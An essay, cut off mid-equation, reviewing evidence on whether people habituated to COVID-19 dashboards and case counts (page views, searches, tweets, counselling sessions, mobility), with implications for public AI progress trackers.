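# Habituation to public dashboards in slow crises: evidence from COVID-19 and its meaning for AI progress trackers

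## What is a public dashboard, and what does it mean to get used to one?

The Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard was a public web page with a world map that showed the number of confirmed cases in each affected country, along with counts of deaths and recoveries. Ensheng Dong, a doctoral student in engineering at Johns Hopkins University, built the first version in about eight hours in January 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Johns Hopkins Covid dashboard* (2023). Dong worked with an adviser, Lauren Gardner, and acted partly out of concern for friends and family in China.

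*An interactive web-based dashboard to track COVID-19 in real time* (Dong, Du and Gardner, 2020) describes a dashboard released to the public on 22 January 2020 and intended for researchers, public health authorities and the general public. For the first ten days, the team gathered all the figures by hand and usually updated the page twice a day. From 1 February, the page took running totals every 15 minutes from DXY, a Chinese medical site, and the team still corrected figures by hand for countries where DXY lagged. By July 2020, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*, the team was collecting reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the page hourly.

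The map was black, with red circles that grew with the outbreaks. "I wanted to alarm people that the situation was getting worse," Dong told The Washington Post in June 2020, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *The world's leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down*. But Dong and Gardner have also said they did not intend to scare anyone, The Baltimore Banner reported in March 2023. The two remarks are consistent if "alarm" means "warn". Still, a page meant to warn people succeeds when they react, which isn't necessary if the page is meant only to inform them.

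In March 2020 the university set up a larger Coronavirus Resource Center around the map, which is why some accounts give March as the starting date. The center stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023. Government Technology's *Johns Hopkins Ends Daily Coronavirus Data Updates* gives three reasons: states and counties were reporting less, home tests had made case counts less accurate, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization now ran comparable pages, which they had lacked at the start. American states and counties had been cutting back their public reporting since 2021, and by early 2023 only Arkansas, New York and Puerto Rico still published cases and deaths every day. The map's final totals were 676,609,955 cases and 6,881,955 deaths. The Baltimore Banner wrote that many people had gone numb to these figures "ages ago". Many people believe this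 about the pandemic, but it is harder to establish whether it is true, and in what sense.

The Johns Hopkins dashboard had many imitators. *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards* (Ivanković, Barbazza et al., 2021) assessed 158 COVID-19 dashboards from 53 countries in July 2020. Each had to report key indicators of the pandemic, display them visually, update them regularly and be open to anyone on the web. More generally, a dashboard is a public page that shows a few key numbers about a situation, updated continuously or on a fixed schedule. Only 20 of the 158 stated both their main purpose and their intended audience, and only 31 included text explaining the quality and meaning of the data. So most of these pages have no stated goal that could be used to judge whether readers were responding too little.

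An AI progress tracker is a public page or series that reports measurements of AI capabilities or hazards and is updated as new models appear. People might want one because few of them can test AI systems themselves, and occasional headlines are a poor guide to how fast the systems are changing. The aim would be calibrated concern, meaning concern that matches the evidence about a risk and rises or falls as that evidence changes.

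### Habituation

A dashboard that people see every day may lose its effect on them. The simplest way this could happen is through what psychologists call habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to tired senses or muscles. *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) defines it in nearly the same way. The standard description comes from a 1966 review by Thompson and Spencer, who listed nine features that recur across many kinds of organism. In August 2007 a group of researchers, including Thompson, met to revise the list. They substantially changed only a few features and added one, on long-term habituation (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009, *Habituation revisited*).

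Texas Wesleyan University's *Unlearned Adaptive Behaviors*, a textbook chapter, gives an everyday example of habituation. Someone sneezes right behind you and you jump. The second sneeze startles you less, and after several more you barely react. Your reaction usually weakens quickly at first and then levels off.

The same scene, over a long lecture, illustrates the other features of habituation. Sneezes every ten seconds lose their effect sooner than sneezes every ten minutes, and quiet sniffles sooner than explosive sneezes. A very strong stimulus may produce no habituation at all. If the sneezer leaves for an hour and comes back, the next sneeze startles you again, at least somewhat. This is spontaneous recovery, the return of a response that had weakened, after the stimulus has been absent for a time. If instead a door slams and the next ordinary sneeze makes you jump, that is dishabituation,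 in which a different or stronger stimulus restores the response to the familiar one. Repeated slams gradually lose this effect. After several rounds of sneezing and silence, you also get used to the sneezes faster in each new round.

Habituation carries over only partly to other stimuli. Once you are used to the sneezes, you may also react less to a cough from the same seat, but you will still react to a fire alarm. Researchers disagree about how much the context matters. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, argue that habituation can be specific to its context, so the same stimulus may get a fresh response in a new setting. But Schmid and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which long-term habituation to a startling sound was specific to the type of stimulus and did not depend on the context.

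Dishabituation also helps to rule out tiredness. If you jump at a sneeze again after the door slams, your ears and muscles were working all along. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, make this argument with a cat that has stopped turning its head towards a bell. If a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn once more. Recordings from the first relay of the cat's auditory system support the argument, because the bell evokes the same electrical activity there before and after the cat stops responding.

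Davis and Egger also describe a complication for applying the 1966 list to public information. The rule that responses decline more when stimuli are frequent or weak holds while the repetitions are going on. But a response is generally smaller soon after the last stimulus, or when the stimulus is weak, whatever the animal has learned. To separate these effects from learning, experimenters exposed animals to different series of sounds and then gave them all the same test. The pattern on that test was the reverse of the rule, with widely spaced sounds leaving a greater lasting decline than closely spaced ones, and strong sounds a greater decline than weak ones.

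Given the reversed results, we cannot safely conclude from the original list that people get used to a weekly number more slowly than a daily one. The same caution applies to threshold alerts, which go out only when a number crosses a level the publisher announced in advance. People may keep responding to these alerts because they are rare, but the animal experiments do not guarantee it.

Repetition can even strengthen a response, which researchers call sensitization. Under Groves and Thompson's 1970 dual-process theory, a novel or intense stimulus triggers both habituation and sensitization, and the observed behaviour is their net effect. A flat response could therefore result from two strong processes that cancel each other out.

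Davis and Egger point out that researchers use "habituation" both for the observed decline in response and for the learning process that is supposed to explain it. Treating the two as the same is often harmless when studying a reflex in a laboratory, because the experimenter plays the same tone each time and controls everything else. But a COVID-19 dashboard showed a different number every day, to people who were also reading the news, getting vaccinated and watching their neighbours. Habituation as a learning process is therefore only one of several possible explanations for a decline in their response.

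### Four things that can fade

"People got used to the numbers" can mean at least four things: they stopped looking at the numbers, they looked but no longer felt alarmed, they stopped acting on them, or they came to misjudge the risk. Each of these can happen without the others.

One possible sign that people are getting used to a dashboard is that they look at it less. In Michigan Public's *As the pandemic ebbs, an influential COVID tracker shuts down*, Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist at Bellevue Hospital in New York when the pandemic began, recalled refreshing the Johns Hopkins page repeatedly through the working day. Someone who later dropped that habit might have become indifferent, or might have still been so alarmed that the page was too upsetting to open. A fall in page views could reflect either. Page views also depend on how much the media cover a subject, so it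 helps to reserve the term "attention saturation" for a fall in public attention while news coverage stays high. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses "saturation" for an effect of this kind in Wikipedia and Reddit activity. "Issue fatigue" is a broader term. *A topic among others*, which draws on interviews with Finnish journalists, applies it to journalists who run out of angles as well as audiences who lose interest.

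Alarm can also fade through psychophysical numbing, in which the emotional response per victim weakens as the number of victims grows. Unlike habituation, which requires repeated exposure, numbing can occur the first time someone reads a very large death toll. The two are hard to tell apart on a dashboard whose totals climb every day, because they occur together.

Acting on a dashboard is distinct from looking at it or feeling something about it. Dong told Times Higher Education that hospitals had used the dashboard to manage their workloads because they could see how many cases were in their area. A hospital manager can do that every morning for two years without feeling anything, and the dashboard will still have served its purpose. Conversely, a bus driver may be frightened by the figures and still go to work because the rent is due. Pandemic fatigue includes both information fatigue,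 a growing weariness of keeping informed, which concerns looking, and behavioural fatigue, a growing weariness of following protective health advice, which concerns acting.

Getting used to a dashboard could also mean judging the risk less accurately. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which risk perception has roughly three components: deliberative (a reasoned estimate), affective (a feeling such as worry) and experiential (a gut sense of being vulnerable). If these are separate, a survey that finds less worry does not show that judgement has got worse. To show that, a researcher has to ask people how large they think the risk is and compare their answers with how large it was.

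### When a weaker response is a mistake

Responding less to a dashboard is a mistake only if the risk has not fallen and the number still gives people new information. During the pandemic, it was not always clear whether these conditions held.

The danger represented by a given case count changed over the pandemic. Vaccines dramatically reduced the risk of dying from an infection, as the World Economic Forum noted when the tracker closed, so other things being equal, a thousand reported cases in 2023 would have justified less fear than a thousand in early 2020. But unreported home tests meant that a thousand reported cases represented more infections than before. Someone who reacted less to the count in 2023 may have been right, but the count alone is not enough to tell.

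The Johns Hopkins map showed running totals, which can only go up unless they are corrected. A reader who saw that Tuesday's total was higher than Monday's learned nothing new, and could reasonably feel nothing. The size of the increase was informative, at least when the reader could not have guessed it from the week before.

Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, argues that habituation itself can be a sensible inference of this sort. Defensive responses are costly. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when something touches them, and folded leaflets interfere with photosynthesis, so a plant that stayed shut through every rainstorm would lose out. In Gershman's model an organism receives noisy signals and estimates how intense the thing behind them is. The strength of its response equals the probability, given all the signals so far, that the true intensity exceeds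 a danger threshold:

$$y = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{x} - \psi}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the organism's current estimate, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about that estimate, $\psi$ is the threshold, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the estimate is one unit below the threshold and the uncertainty is also one unit, the response is about 16%. If more signals of the same kind then halve the uncertainty without changing the estimate, the response falls to about 2%, because the organism is now surer that the thing is harmless.

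If the estimate is one unit *above* the threshold, the same halving of uncertainty raises the response from about 84% to about 98%, which is sensitization. Repetition makes the organism more certain, and whether its response grows or shrinks depends on which side of the threshold its estimate is on. The model also produces spontaneous recovery, because uncertainty rises again when the signals stop. In Gershman's simulations, the model reproduces the major characteristics of habituation. This supports the claim that a habituated response can be rational, though it does not show that any particular habituated response is.

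The inference may work less well for dashboards than for *Mimosa*. The plant learns about rain by being rained on. But someone who checks the death toll every evening and then eats dinner undisturbed repeatedly learns that *reading the number* is harmless, which is true but is almost no evidence about the epidemic. If part of the mind treats the number as the stimulus and the quiet evening as the outcome, the response could fade as it does in the model even though the danger hasn't changed.

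Calibrated concern therefore requires responsiveness as well as the right level of worry on a given day. Responsiveness is how much concern or behaviour changes for a given change in the published number. Someone who worries the same amount every day, whatever the figures, will sometimes be right by luck but is not responsive. Constant alarm is not calibrated for the same reason, and neither is keeping up the first week's reaction, which may also have been too strong or too weak to begin with. A survey that asks only how worried people are can easily miss a loss of responsiveness, because average worry can look reasonable for months until the risk changes and people don't adjust.

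## Did people stop looking at the COVID-19 numbers?

The Johns Hopkins dashboard had over 69 million views on 29 March 2020, its busiest day. It had received 3.6 billion views by 1 June 2022, according to *The Johns Hopkins University Center for Systems Science and Engineering COVID-19 Dashboard* (Dong, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2022). That is an average of about 4.2 million a day over the 861 days since the dashboard's release, so the busiest day had about 16 times the average.

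The average doesn't show how traffic changed over time. Traffic could have collapsed in April 2020 and stayed low, or fallen and come back with every wave, and the total would be the same. An earlier count helps a little. *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19* (2020) reports that the dashboard had 140 million views by mid-February 2020, which is between five and six million a day. If traffic later held at even half its peak level for a month, that month added about a billion views, leaving roughly three million a day for the rest of the period. So the dashboard probably got fewer views on an ordinary day in 2021 than on a day in early February 2020, when nearly all known cases were in China.

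Johns Hopkins Medicine, looking back on the first year of the pandemic, put the dashboard at more than a billion views. That doesn't establish that most of the 3.6 billion views came after the first year, because "more than a billion" could mean a much larger number. The site had 69 million views in a single day and could have passed a billion by April 2020.

Traffic figures also count different things. A view is one load of a page. A hit, or request, is one call to the server, and a page with a map makes many of them. The Johns Hopkins dashboard had 226 billion requests by June 2022, or about 63 for every view. *A thank you to Johns Hopkins University*, from Esri, which supplied the mapping software, gives 14.8 billion "views" for the dashboard's biggest day, which it dates to 20 March. That is more than 200 times the 69 million, so it can hardly be a count of page views. A count of users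 is different again, because one person who refreshes the page all day is one user but dozens of views. The 2.5 billion views that Michigan Public reported in February 2023 were for the whole Coronavirus Resource Center, yet that is fewer than the dashboard alone had eight months earlier. These figures are safe to compare only when the same people counted them in the same way.

### Two dashboards with later peaks

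The British government's dashboard set its records much later. Public Health England, which ran it at first, reported 76.5 million hits in 24 hours at the height of the third lockdown, in early 2021. The busiest minute came on 22 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which had taken over the dashboard by then, reported 529,230 hits in that minute (*Reporting the vital statistics*, 2022). This record shows that many people were still looking at the dashboard 21 months after it launched.

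But the records do not show that as many people were looking as in spring 2020. The dashboard began with four measures of cases and deaths and had nearly 200 a year later, so one visit may have produced more hits. Automated downloads also add hits. A record for a single minute also depends on how many people arrive at once, and the British dashboard published new figures at 4pm, which gave people a reason to visit at the same time.

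Even the number of users is uncertain. UKHSA gave an average of 100,000 a day in January 2022, while a case study published by the UK Statistics Authority gives a million. Public Health England had counted about 19 million page views a week in early 2021, or 2.7 million a day. That would be 27 pages a day for each of 100,000 users, but fewer than three each for a million. The larger figure is easier to believe, unless the audience shrank enormously between early 2021 and January 2022, which the December record makes unlikely.

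The best evidence of how viewing changed over time comes from a smaller dashboard in South Africa. *Evaluation of a public COVID-19 dashboard in the Western Cape, South Africa* (Ismail, Morden and colleagues, 2022) reports daily views of the provincial government's page for a year from its launch on 30 April 2020. Median daily views were 13,903 in the first two weeks, 8,950 over the rest of the first wave, and 3,469 in the lull that followed. The median rose to 4,779 in the second wave, with a high of 10,984 as cases peaked in January 2021, and fell to 3,140 in the next lull.

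People in the Western Cape returned to the province's COVID-19 dashboard when cases rose, but a typical day in the second wave had only about half the views of a typical day in the first. Views were almost the same in the two lulls, which were about six months apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Views seem to have dropped to a stable level and risen from it when cases rose, rather than declining steadily. The launch figure is a poor baseline because the province's premier presented the dashboard himself, the media covered it heavily, and some of the first visitors were probably just curious about a new website.

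### How attention fell in spring 2020

News readers lost interest quickly. Nieman Lab (2020) collected figures from Taboola, a company that tracks traffic across a network of news sites. Articles mentioning "coronavirus" or "covid" had about 300 million views in the week to 9 March 2020, 1.68 billion in the week to 23 March and 980 million in the week to 13 April. Views had fallen 42% in three weeks but were still more than three times their early March level. Total traffic to American news sites had fallen from a peak of 52% above its pre-pandemic average to 13% above it. By the end of March, another analytics firm, Chartbeat, was warning publishers of "coronavirus fatigue".

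At the peak, coronavirus stories made up 54% of news traffic in Taboola's data, 35% in Chartbeat's and 15% in a third firm's. Despite these differences, all the firms recorded a decline, and it began while the American outbreak was still growing.

The same thing seems to have happened earlier in China, although the measurement there is harder to interpret. Cui and Kertész (2020), in *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo*, recorded the site's list of its 50 most searched hashtags every five minutes from mid-December 2019 to mid-April 2020. They worked out how long COVID-19 hashtags stayed on the list, averaging over all those that had appeared so far. From 22 January to 18 February, this average fell along the curve

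$$f(t) = 4.13\,e^{-0.31t} + 5.72$$

where $t$ is in days and the result is in hours. The average therefore started near ten hours and dropped towards a floor of just under six, with half of the remaining gap closing every 2.2 days or so. After 18 February the decline was slower.

People may have been following the epidemic as closely as ever while spending less time on each piece of it, even though hashtags stayed on the list for less time. COVID-19 hashtags quickly filled between 30% and 70% of the places, so they were pushing each other off. Cui and Kertész also found signs that Weibo was intervening, as some hashtags stayed at rank 29 or 34 for unusually long and then vanished. The number of new COVID-19 hashtags rebounded in March as the virus spread abroad.

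In *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Nicolò Gozzi and colleagues tried to measure more directly how attention depends on news. They studied Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada from February to mid-May 2020. They measured coverage using 227,768 online articles and 13,448 YouTube videos from news organisations. They measured attention using 278 million views of Wikipedia pages related to COVID-19 and comments on Reddit's main coronavirus forum by users who had mentioned where they lived. In all four countries, attention peaked before either coverage or cases did, then dropped sharply while both stayed high.

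Gozzi and colleagues then fitted three models to each country's data:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{I:}\quad & y_t = \alpha_1\,\text{incidence}_t + u_t \\
\text{II:}\quad & y_t = \alpha_1\,\text{news}_t + u_t \\
\text{III:}\quad & y_t = \alpha_1\,\text{news}_t + \alpha_2\,\text{newsMEM}_t + u_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $y_t$ is attention at time $t$, either Reddit comments or Wikipedia views, and $u_t$ is the error. Model I predicts attention from the country's new cases and Model II from the volume of news. Model III adds a memory term, newsMEM, which is a running total of news in which each article's weight decays exponentially with age. The researchers chose the decay rate that gave the best fit.

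The coefficient on the memory term, $\alpha_2$, was negative in every country, for both Reddit and Wikipedia, so a given amount of news drew less attention when there had already been a lot of it. For American Reddit comments, the coefficients were 1.03 on news and −0.51 on memory. In the model's units, one unit of news predicts 1.03 units of comments if there was no earlier coverage. If earlier coverage has built up one unit of memory, the same news predicts 0.52 units, about half as much.

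The table gives the adjusted $R^2$ of each model, roughly the share of the variation in attention that the model accounts for. The first three columns of figures are for Reddit comments and the last three are for Wikipedia views.

| Country | Reddit, I: cases | Reddit, II: news | Reddit, III: news and memory | Wikipedia, I: cases | Wikipedia, II: news | Wikipedia, III: news and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
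| Italy | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| United States | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Canada | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Outside Italy, replacing cases with news improved the fit by far the most. In Italy, cases predicted Wikipedia views nearly as well as news did, probably because Italian coverage followed domestic cases closely (correlation 0.92). Adding memory raised the fit by a further 0.06 to 0.14.

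This is good evidence that attention fell faster than coverage did, but weaker evidence about why. The data cover about 14 weeks with a single rise and fall, and attention peaked before coverage, so almost anything that accumulated over those weeks would probably have had a negative coefficient. Knowledge accumulated too, and someone who read the Wikipedia article on coronaviruses in March had little need to read it again in April, however worried they were. Reddit users also tended to be young and male, so they may not resemble the people who were watching dashboards.

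People also moved from one topic to another, which explains some of the decline in attention to any one number. On Reddit, interest in schools, care facilities and lockdown rose and fell quickly, while reopening, vaccines and immunity became prominent towards May. A year later, Public Health England found that users of its dashboard had become more interested in vaccinations and cases and less interested in deaths and testing.

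### What happened in the later waves

Because the memory term in Model III fades, the model implies that after a long enough quiet spell in coverage, attention should respond to the next burst of news as strongly as it did at first. The model's data could not test this because they end in May 2020, before any quiet spell. Later waves provide a rough test, and in most places attention only partly recovered.

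In *Public interest trends for Covid-19 and alignment with the disease trajectory*, Ziakas and Mylonakis (2023) tracked Google searches for "coronavirus" and "covid" in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and Germany until November 2022. Searches peaked in March 2020 and fell below 20% of that level within three months. They then fluctuated around 20% until the end of 2021, rose briefly but sharply with Omicron, and settled at about 10%. In *Public interest trends for COVID-19 and pandemic trajectory*, Ziakas and Mylonakis (2024) looked at individual American states and found nearly the same curve in all of them, with searches never again coming close to the March 2020 peak.

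Searches still rose with each wave. Around the turn of 2021, they spiked while cases were still climbing, up to two weeks before the peak. Ziakas and Mylonakis compared the search curves with those for cases and deaths using a method that stretches and shifts curves in time, by up to eight weeks, and then scores how well their shapes match on a scale from 0 to 1. Searches matched deaths (0.60 to 0.79 across the six countries) somewhat better than cases (0.50 to 0.76).

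A high score here means only that searches and deaths rose and fell in a similar pattern, because the researchers rescaled the curves for cases and deaths to run from 0 to 100, and Google's search figures already come on a similar scale. It does not mean that a thousand deaths drew as many searches in 2022 as in 2020. Comparing the heights of the spikes is more informative on that point, and the later search spikes were disproportionately small for the death tolls that followed.

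Other countries and sources mostly agree:

- In Italy, web searches from August 2020 to March 2021 were 58% below their level in the first lockdown, but they rose steeply with cases that autumn, according to *Influence of Mass Media on Italian Web Users During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.
- In Japan, the share of tweets that concerned COVID-19 was 56% to 62% of its first-wave level in waves two to five, 32% in the sixth and 22% in the seventh, as *COVID-19 case prediction using emotion trends via Twitter emoji analysis* reports. Part of this drop came from people tweeting more about everything else. The number of COVID-19 tweets fell less, to 37% of the first wave's.
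- In Pakistan, the link to the numbers was weak from the beginning. Fatima, Rextin and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Information Seeking and Sharing Behavior*, found that searches in the first wave had a correlation of only 0.27 with daily cases and 0.23 with daily deaths. Interest waned and revived when something new or shocking happened, which is what dishabituation would look like, but also what one would expect of anyone who follows the news.

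All the search studies measure interest against the unusual weeks of March 2020, when people were finding out what the virus was. *Forecasting and Surveillance of COVID-19 Spread Using Google Trends*, a literature review, links the later decline in searches to symptoms and protective measures having become common knowledge. Search data also miss the most regular readers, who can open a bookmarked dashboard without typing "covid" into Google.

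Some of those readers checked the numbers every day. One retired data worker, commenting under Public Health England's anniversary post, described putting the kettle on at 16:00 each day and waiting until 16:10 to look, in case the figures were late. In the Western Cape, Ismail and colleagues surveyed 794 visitors to the dashboard in May 2021, a year after its launch. They found that 65% of those over 70 viewed it daily, against about 30% of those under 30. The survey was a pop-up on the dashboard, so it missed anyone who had stopped visiting. A British survey of 2,563 adults in autumn 2021 did include such people. *21 per cent decrease in British adults who are 'very aware'* reports that respondents had engaged with COVID-19 information less often since March 2021 than in 2020, and that the drop seemed larger among the young. The people who kept looking were disproportionately older and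 so in more danger from the virus, though retired people also have more time.

### How much did the supply of news and data matter?

If newspapers print fewer stories about a virus, people will read fewer, even if their interest hasn't changed. Whether a drop in attention counts as saturation therefore depends on whether coverage fell too. Gozzi and colleagues found that coverage stayed high into May 2020. But *Pandemic Pulse* (2020), which drew on 7.6 million news articles, shows coverage peaking in March and then falling steadily, even as new American cases rose to their peak on 24 April. The two collections contain different outlets, which may explain the disagreement. If the *Pandemic Pulse* collection is closer to what Americans saw, some of the apparent saturation was due to reduced coverage.

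The supply of new information affects when people pay attention. The British dashboard had around 30,000 hits a minute just before 4pm and 250,000 to 300,000 as soon as the new figures came out. *Sudden Attention Shifts on Wikipedia During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) notes that the Swedish Wikipedia's article on the country's outbreak drew a large readership as soon as editors created it on 22 March 2020. Search curves were also nearly identical across American states, even though the outbreak did not hit every state at the same time, which suggests that national news mattered more than local numbers. Gozzi and colleagues cite a similar pattern in the 2016 Zika epidemic, when news drove attention up and down together across the states, regardless of the local risk.

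Yet supply can't be the whole explanation. The Western Cape dashboard was available throughout its first year, but its views fell by three quarters, more than tripled from that low on the busiest day of the second wave, and then fell again. News coverage may have brought some of those people back, but coverage tends to grow when cases and deaths do. Ziakas and Mylonakis consider it impossible to separate the media's contribution from other influences. News organisations also watch their traffic, so a loss of public interest can be a cause of reduced coverage as well as a result of it.

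Publishers eventually cut the supply of data too. On 1 July 2022 the British dashboard moved from daily to weekly updates. UKHSA said in *The COVID-19 Dashboard Moves to Weekly Updates* (2022) that it made the change because vaccines and treatments had reduced the risks, managing the disease no longer required rapid responses to daily data, and a weekly schedule matched those for other respiratory infections and for COVID-19 in Scotland and Wales. It did not cite a loss of readers, and it still described the dashboard as popular. Any drop in visits after that date is poor evidence of lost interest, because the dashboard now had new data only once a week. In December 2023 the agency replaced it with a dashboard covering a range of health threats (UKHSA, 2023).

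## Did the same numbers move people less as the pandemic went on?

People who kept looking at the COVID-19 numbers may still have reacted to them less. The cleanest test would show people the same number at different points in the pandemic and measure how worried they became and what they did next. The studies below instead compare published case and death counts with the words people used online or with their movements, recorded by their phones. These comparisons can show that reactions weakened, but it is harder to show from them that repetition was the cause.

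### Feelings in tweets and counselling sessions

In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) analysed roughly 20 million tweets about COVID-19 from 12 countries, posted between March and mid-June 2020. They counted words in categories such as anxiety, anger and death, and compared each country's daily average with the normal rate on Twitter. Emotional words were most common in mid-to-late March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and most Western countries tightened restrictions. After that they became rarer, while words about death became more common. When a country reported more deaths, its tweets tended to contain more words about death and fewer emotional words.

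Positive emotion declined along with anger and anxiety, so people weren't simply becoming less afraid. Some accounts belonged to news organisations, companies and bots, which may have written about the pandemic in a dry style regardless of how people felt. Because every tweet in the collection concerned COVID-19, the data can't show attention saturation.

Dyer and Kolic attribute the pattern to psychophysical numbing, in which each victim counts for less as the toll grows. They tested two formulas from psychophysics, the study of how the size of a stimulus relates to the sensation it causes. The Weber–Fechner law starts from the idea that the smallest change a person can notice is proportional to what is already there. Someone holding a heavy suitcase won't notice an extra book, but someone holding a single book will. It follows that the perceived magnitude $p$ grows with the logarithm of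 the stimulus $s$:

$$p = k \log\frac{s}{s_0}$$

Here $k$ is the person's sensitivity and $s_0$ is the smallest stimulus they can perceive. Under this law, a rise from 10 daily deaths to 20 adds as much to the perceived magnitude as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The alternative is a power law:

$$p = \nu s^{\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, perceived magnitude grows more slowly than the stimulus. Dyer and Kolic cite laboratory experiments on war deaths in which the best-fitting exponent was 0.32. With that exponent, doubling the deaths raises the perceived magnitude by only about 25% ($2^{0.32} \approx 1.25$), and a thousand deaths feel about nine times as bad as one.

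In the tweets, the power-law exponent for talk of death ranged from 0.085 in Chile to 0.363 in Australia, excluding Spain, where neither law fitted. At those exponents, doubling the daily deaths would raise the score for talk of death by about 6% in Chile and 29% in Australia. The evidence for a curved relationship is clear in the United States, where a straight line fitted much worse than either law, but weaker elsewhere. The average error across the 12 countries, as a fraction of the range of the scores, was 0.149 for the Weber–Fechner law, 0.151 for the power law and 0.160 for a straight line. The straight line fitted best in India, Nigeria and Spain.

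These formulas describe how much people wrote about death, but they can't explain why the writing became less emotional. Under both, more deaths always produce a larger total response, even though each extra death adds less. If emotion fell while deaths rose, something else must have reduced it.

Habituation is one candidate, and it differs from compression by size. A small change to the power law shows how:

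$$p_t = \nu_t\, s_t^{\beta}$$

Compression means that $\beta$ is less than 1, whereas habituation would be a fall in $\nu_t$ over time. For a reader with a $\beta$ of 0.32, 1,000 daily deaths feel the same in January 2021 as in April 2020 if $\nu_t$ stays constant. If $\nu_t$ has halved by January, 1,000 daily deaths feel like about 115 did in April.

To separate the effect of more deaths from the effect of time passing, a researcher needs similar numbers to occur at different times. But deaths rose for much of the three months that Dyer and Kolic studied, so "less emotion when there were more deaths" may just mean "less emotion later on". The news was also most surprising in March, and they cite earlier research in which unexpected events drew stronger emotional reactions on Twitter.

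They also checked whether words about death and words about emotion appeared in the same tweet less often when daily deaths were high. In nine of the 12 countries, the separation between the two kinds of words followed deaths more closely than it did in randomised versions of the data, though in some of these the difference was negligible. They do not consider this evidence definitive, and it has the same problem with timing.

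A longer series of tweets gives better evidence that the response itself weakened. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* (Vargas, Maier and colleagues, 2021) tracked about a hundred negative words across around 120 million English-language tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020 to June 2021. Negative words became rarer relative to the number of tweets, even in late 2020, when American deaths soared. If people had kept responding to the numbers in the same way, they would have become more upset as deaths rose that winter, even if each additional death affected them less than the one before.

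Vaccination makes the fall in negative language harder to attribute to habituation. The fall was fastest once vaccination campaigns began in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and Vargas and colleagues attribute much of it to vaccination. Their word list also includes "bored", "mind" and "covidiot", so it measures much more than fear. Negative words spiked for a few days in October 2020, probably because Donald Trump had tested positive, which suggests that Twitter users could still react strongly to a striking event.

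None of these counts shows what a particular tweeter was reacting to. Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, addressed this by pairing 1,465 tweets from January to early December 2020 with the news articles they shared. The researchers measured the percentage of words in each tweet and article that expressed anxiety, such as "risk" and "worried". They divided the pairs into four groups by the total American death toll on the day of the tweet.

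The study's abstract says people became desensitised, but the results only weakly support this. When the toll was lowest, each additional percentage point of anxiety words in an article multiplied the odds that the tweet contained any anxiety words by 2.65. Once the toll passed about 134,000, the baseline odds of an anxious tweet were less than half what they had been. Tweets were therefore calmer later in the year, but desensitisation to the news would mean that an anxious article had less effect on the tweet than before.

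The statistical model tests for this with interaction terms, which measure how the link between article and tweet changed from one group to another. None was significant at the usual 5% level. For the odds of a tweet containing any anxiety words, the estimates don't even show a decline:

| Total American deaths | Multiplier on the odds of an anxious tweet, per percentage point of anxiety words in the article |
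|---|---|
| Up to 22,252 | 2.65 |
| 22,253 to 133,665 | 1.9 |
| 133,666 to 193,321 | 3.5 |
| 193,322 or more | 5.0 |

The last three figures come from multiplying 2.65 by each interaction term. Among tweets that contained anxiety words, the *amount* of anxiety may have become less closely tied to the article, but the strongest result of this kind had a p-value of 0.06. Because a running total of deaths can only rise, even a clear result could not have separated the effect of a larger toll from the effect of time passing.

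People in Hong Kong saw case numbers rise in four waves. *Variability in the psychological impact of four waves of COVID-19* (Chan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined transcripts from Open Up, a free text-based counselling service for people aged 11 to 35. From January 2020 to January 2021, help-seekers mentioned COVID-19 in 5,103 of 34,781 sessions. In the first wave, daily mentions followed the previous day's case count. They also followed case numbers in the third wave, but not in the fourth, which began in late November 2020.

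Chan and colleagues then used data from before the fourth wave to forecast how often help-seekers would mention the virus during it. The model predicted a rise from 85 sessions a week to 148 in late November and 156 in early December, but the actual numbers were lower. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had become habituated, which they consider a form of resilience.

Their results are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. None of their daily models fitted the second wave either, so the link to case numbers had already disappeared once and come back. The model also forecast the number of sessions mentioning COVID-19, not their share of all sessions, so a sharp drop in total counselling sessions in late November could account for part of the shortfall. Good news about vaccines arrived at about the same time, although Hong Kong did not begin vaccinating until February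 2021 and many young people there distrusted the vaccines.

### Going out in Japan

A longer study, *Unravelling habituation for COVID-19-related information* (Fukui, 2024), tested whether people's behaviour became less responsive in Japan's 47 prefectures. It covered 850 days and six waves, from February 2020 to June 2022. The main outcome was the change, from the same day a week earlier, in Google's index of visits to shops and places of recreation. The index gives the percentage difference from a baseline in January and early February 2020. If visits were 10% below the baseline last Tuesday and 15% below it this Tuesday, the change is −5 percentage points.

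The model relates this change to the growth in cases over a week. Leaving out most of the terms, it looks like this:

$$\Delta y_{it} = \beta_s\,\Delta \ln(\text{cases}_{i,t-p}) + \gamma_s E_{it} + \dots$$

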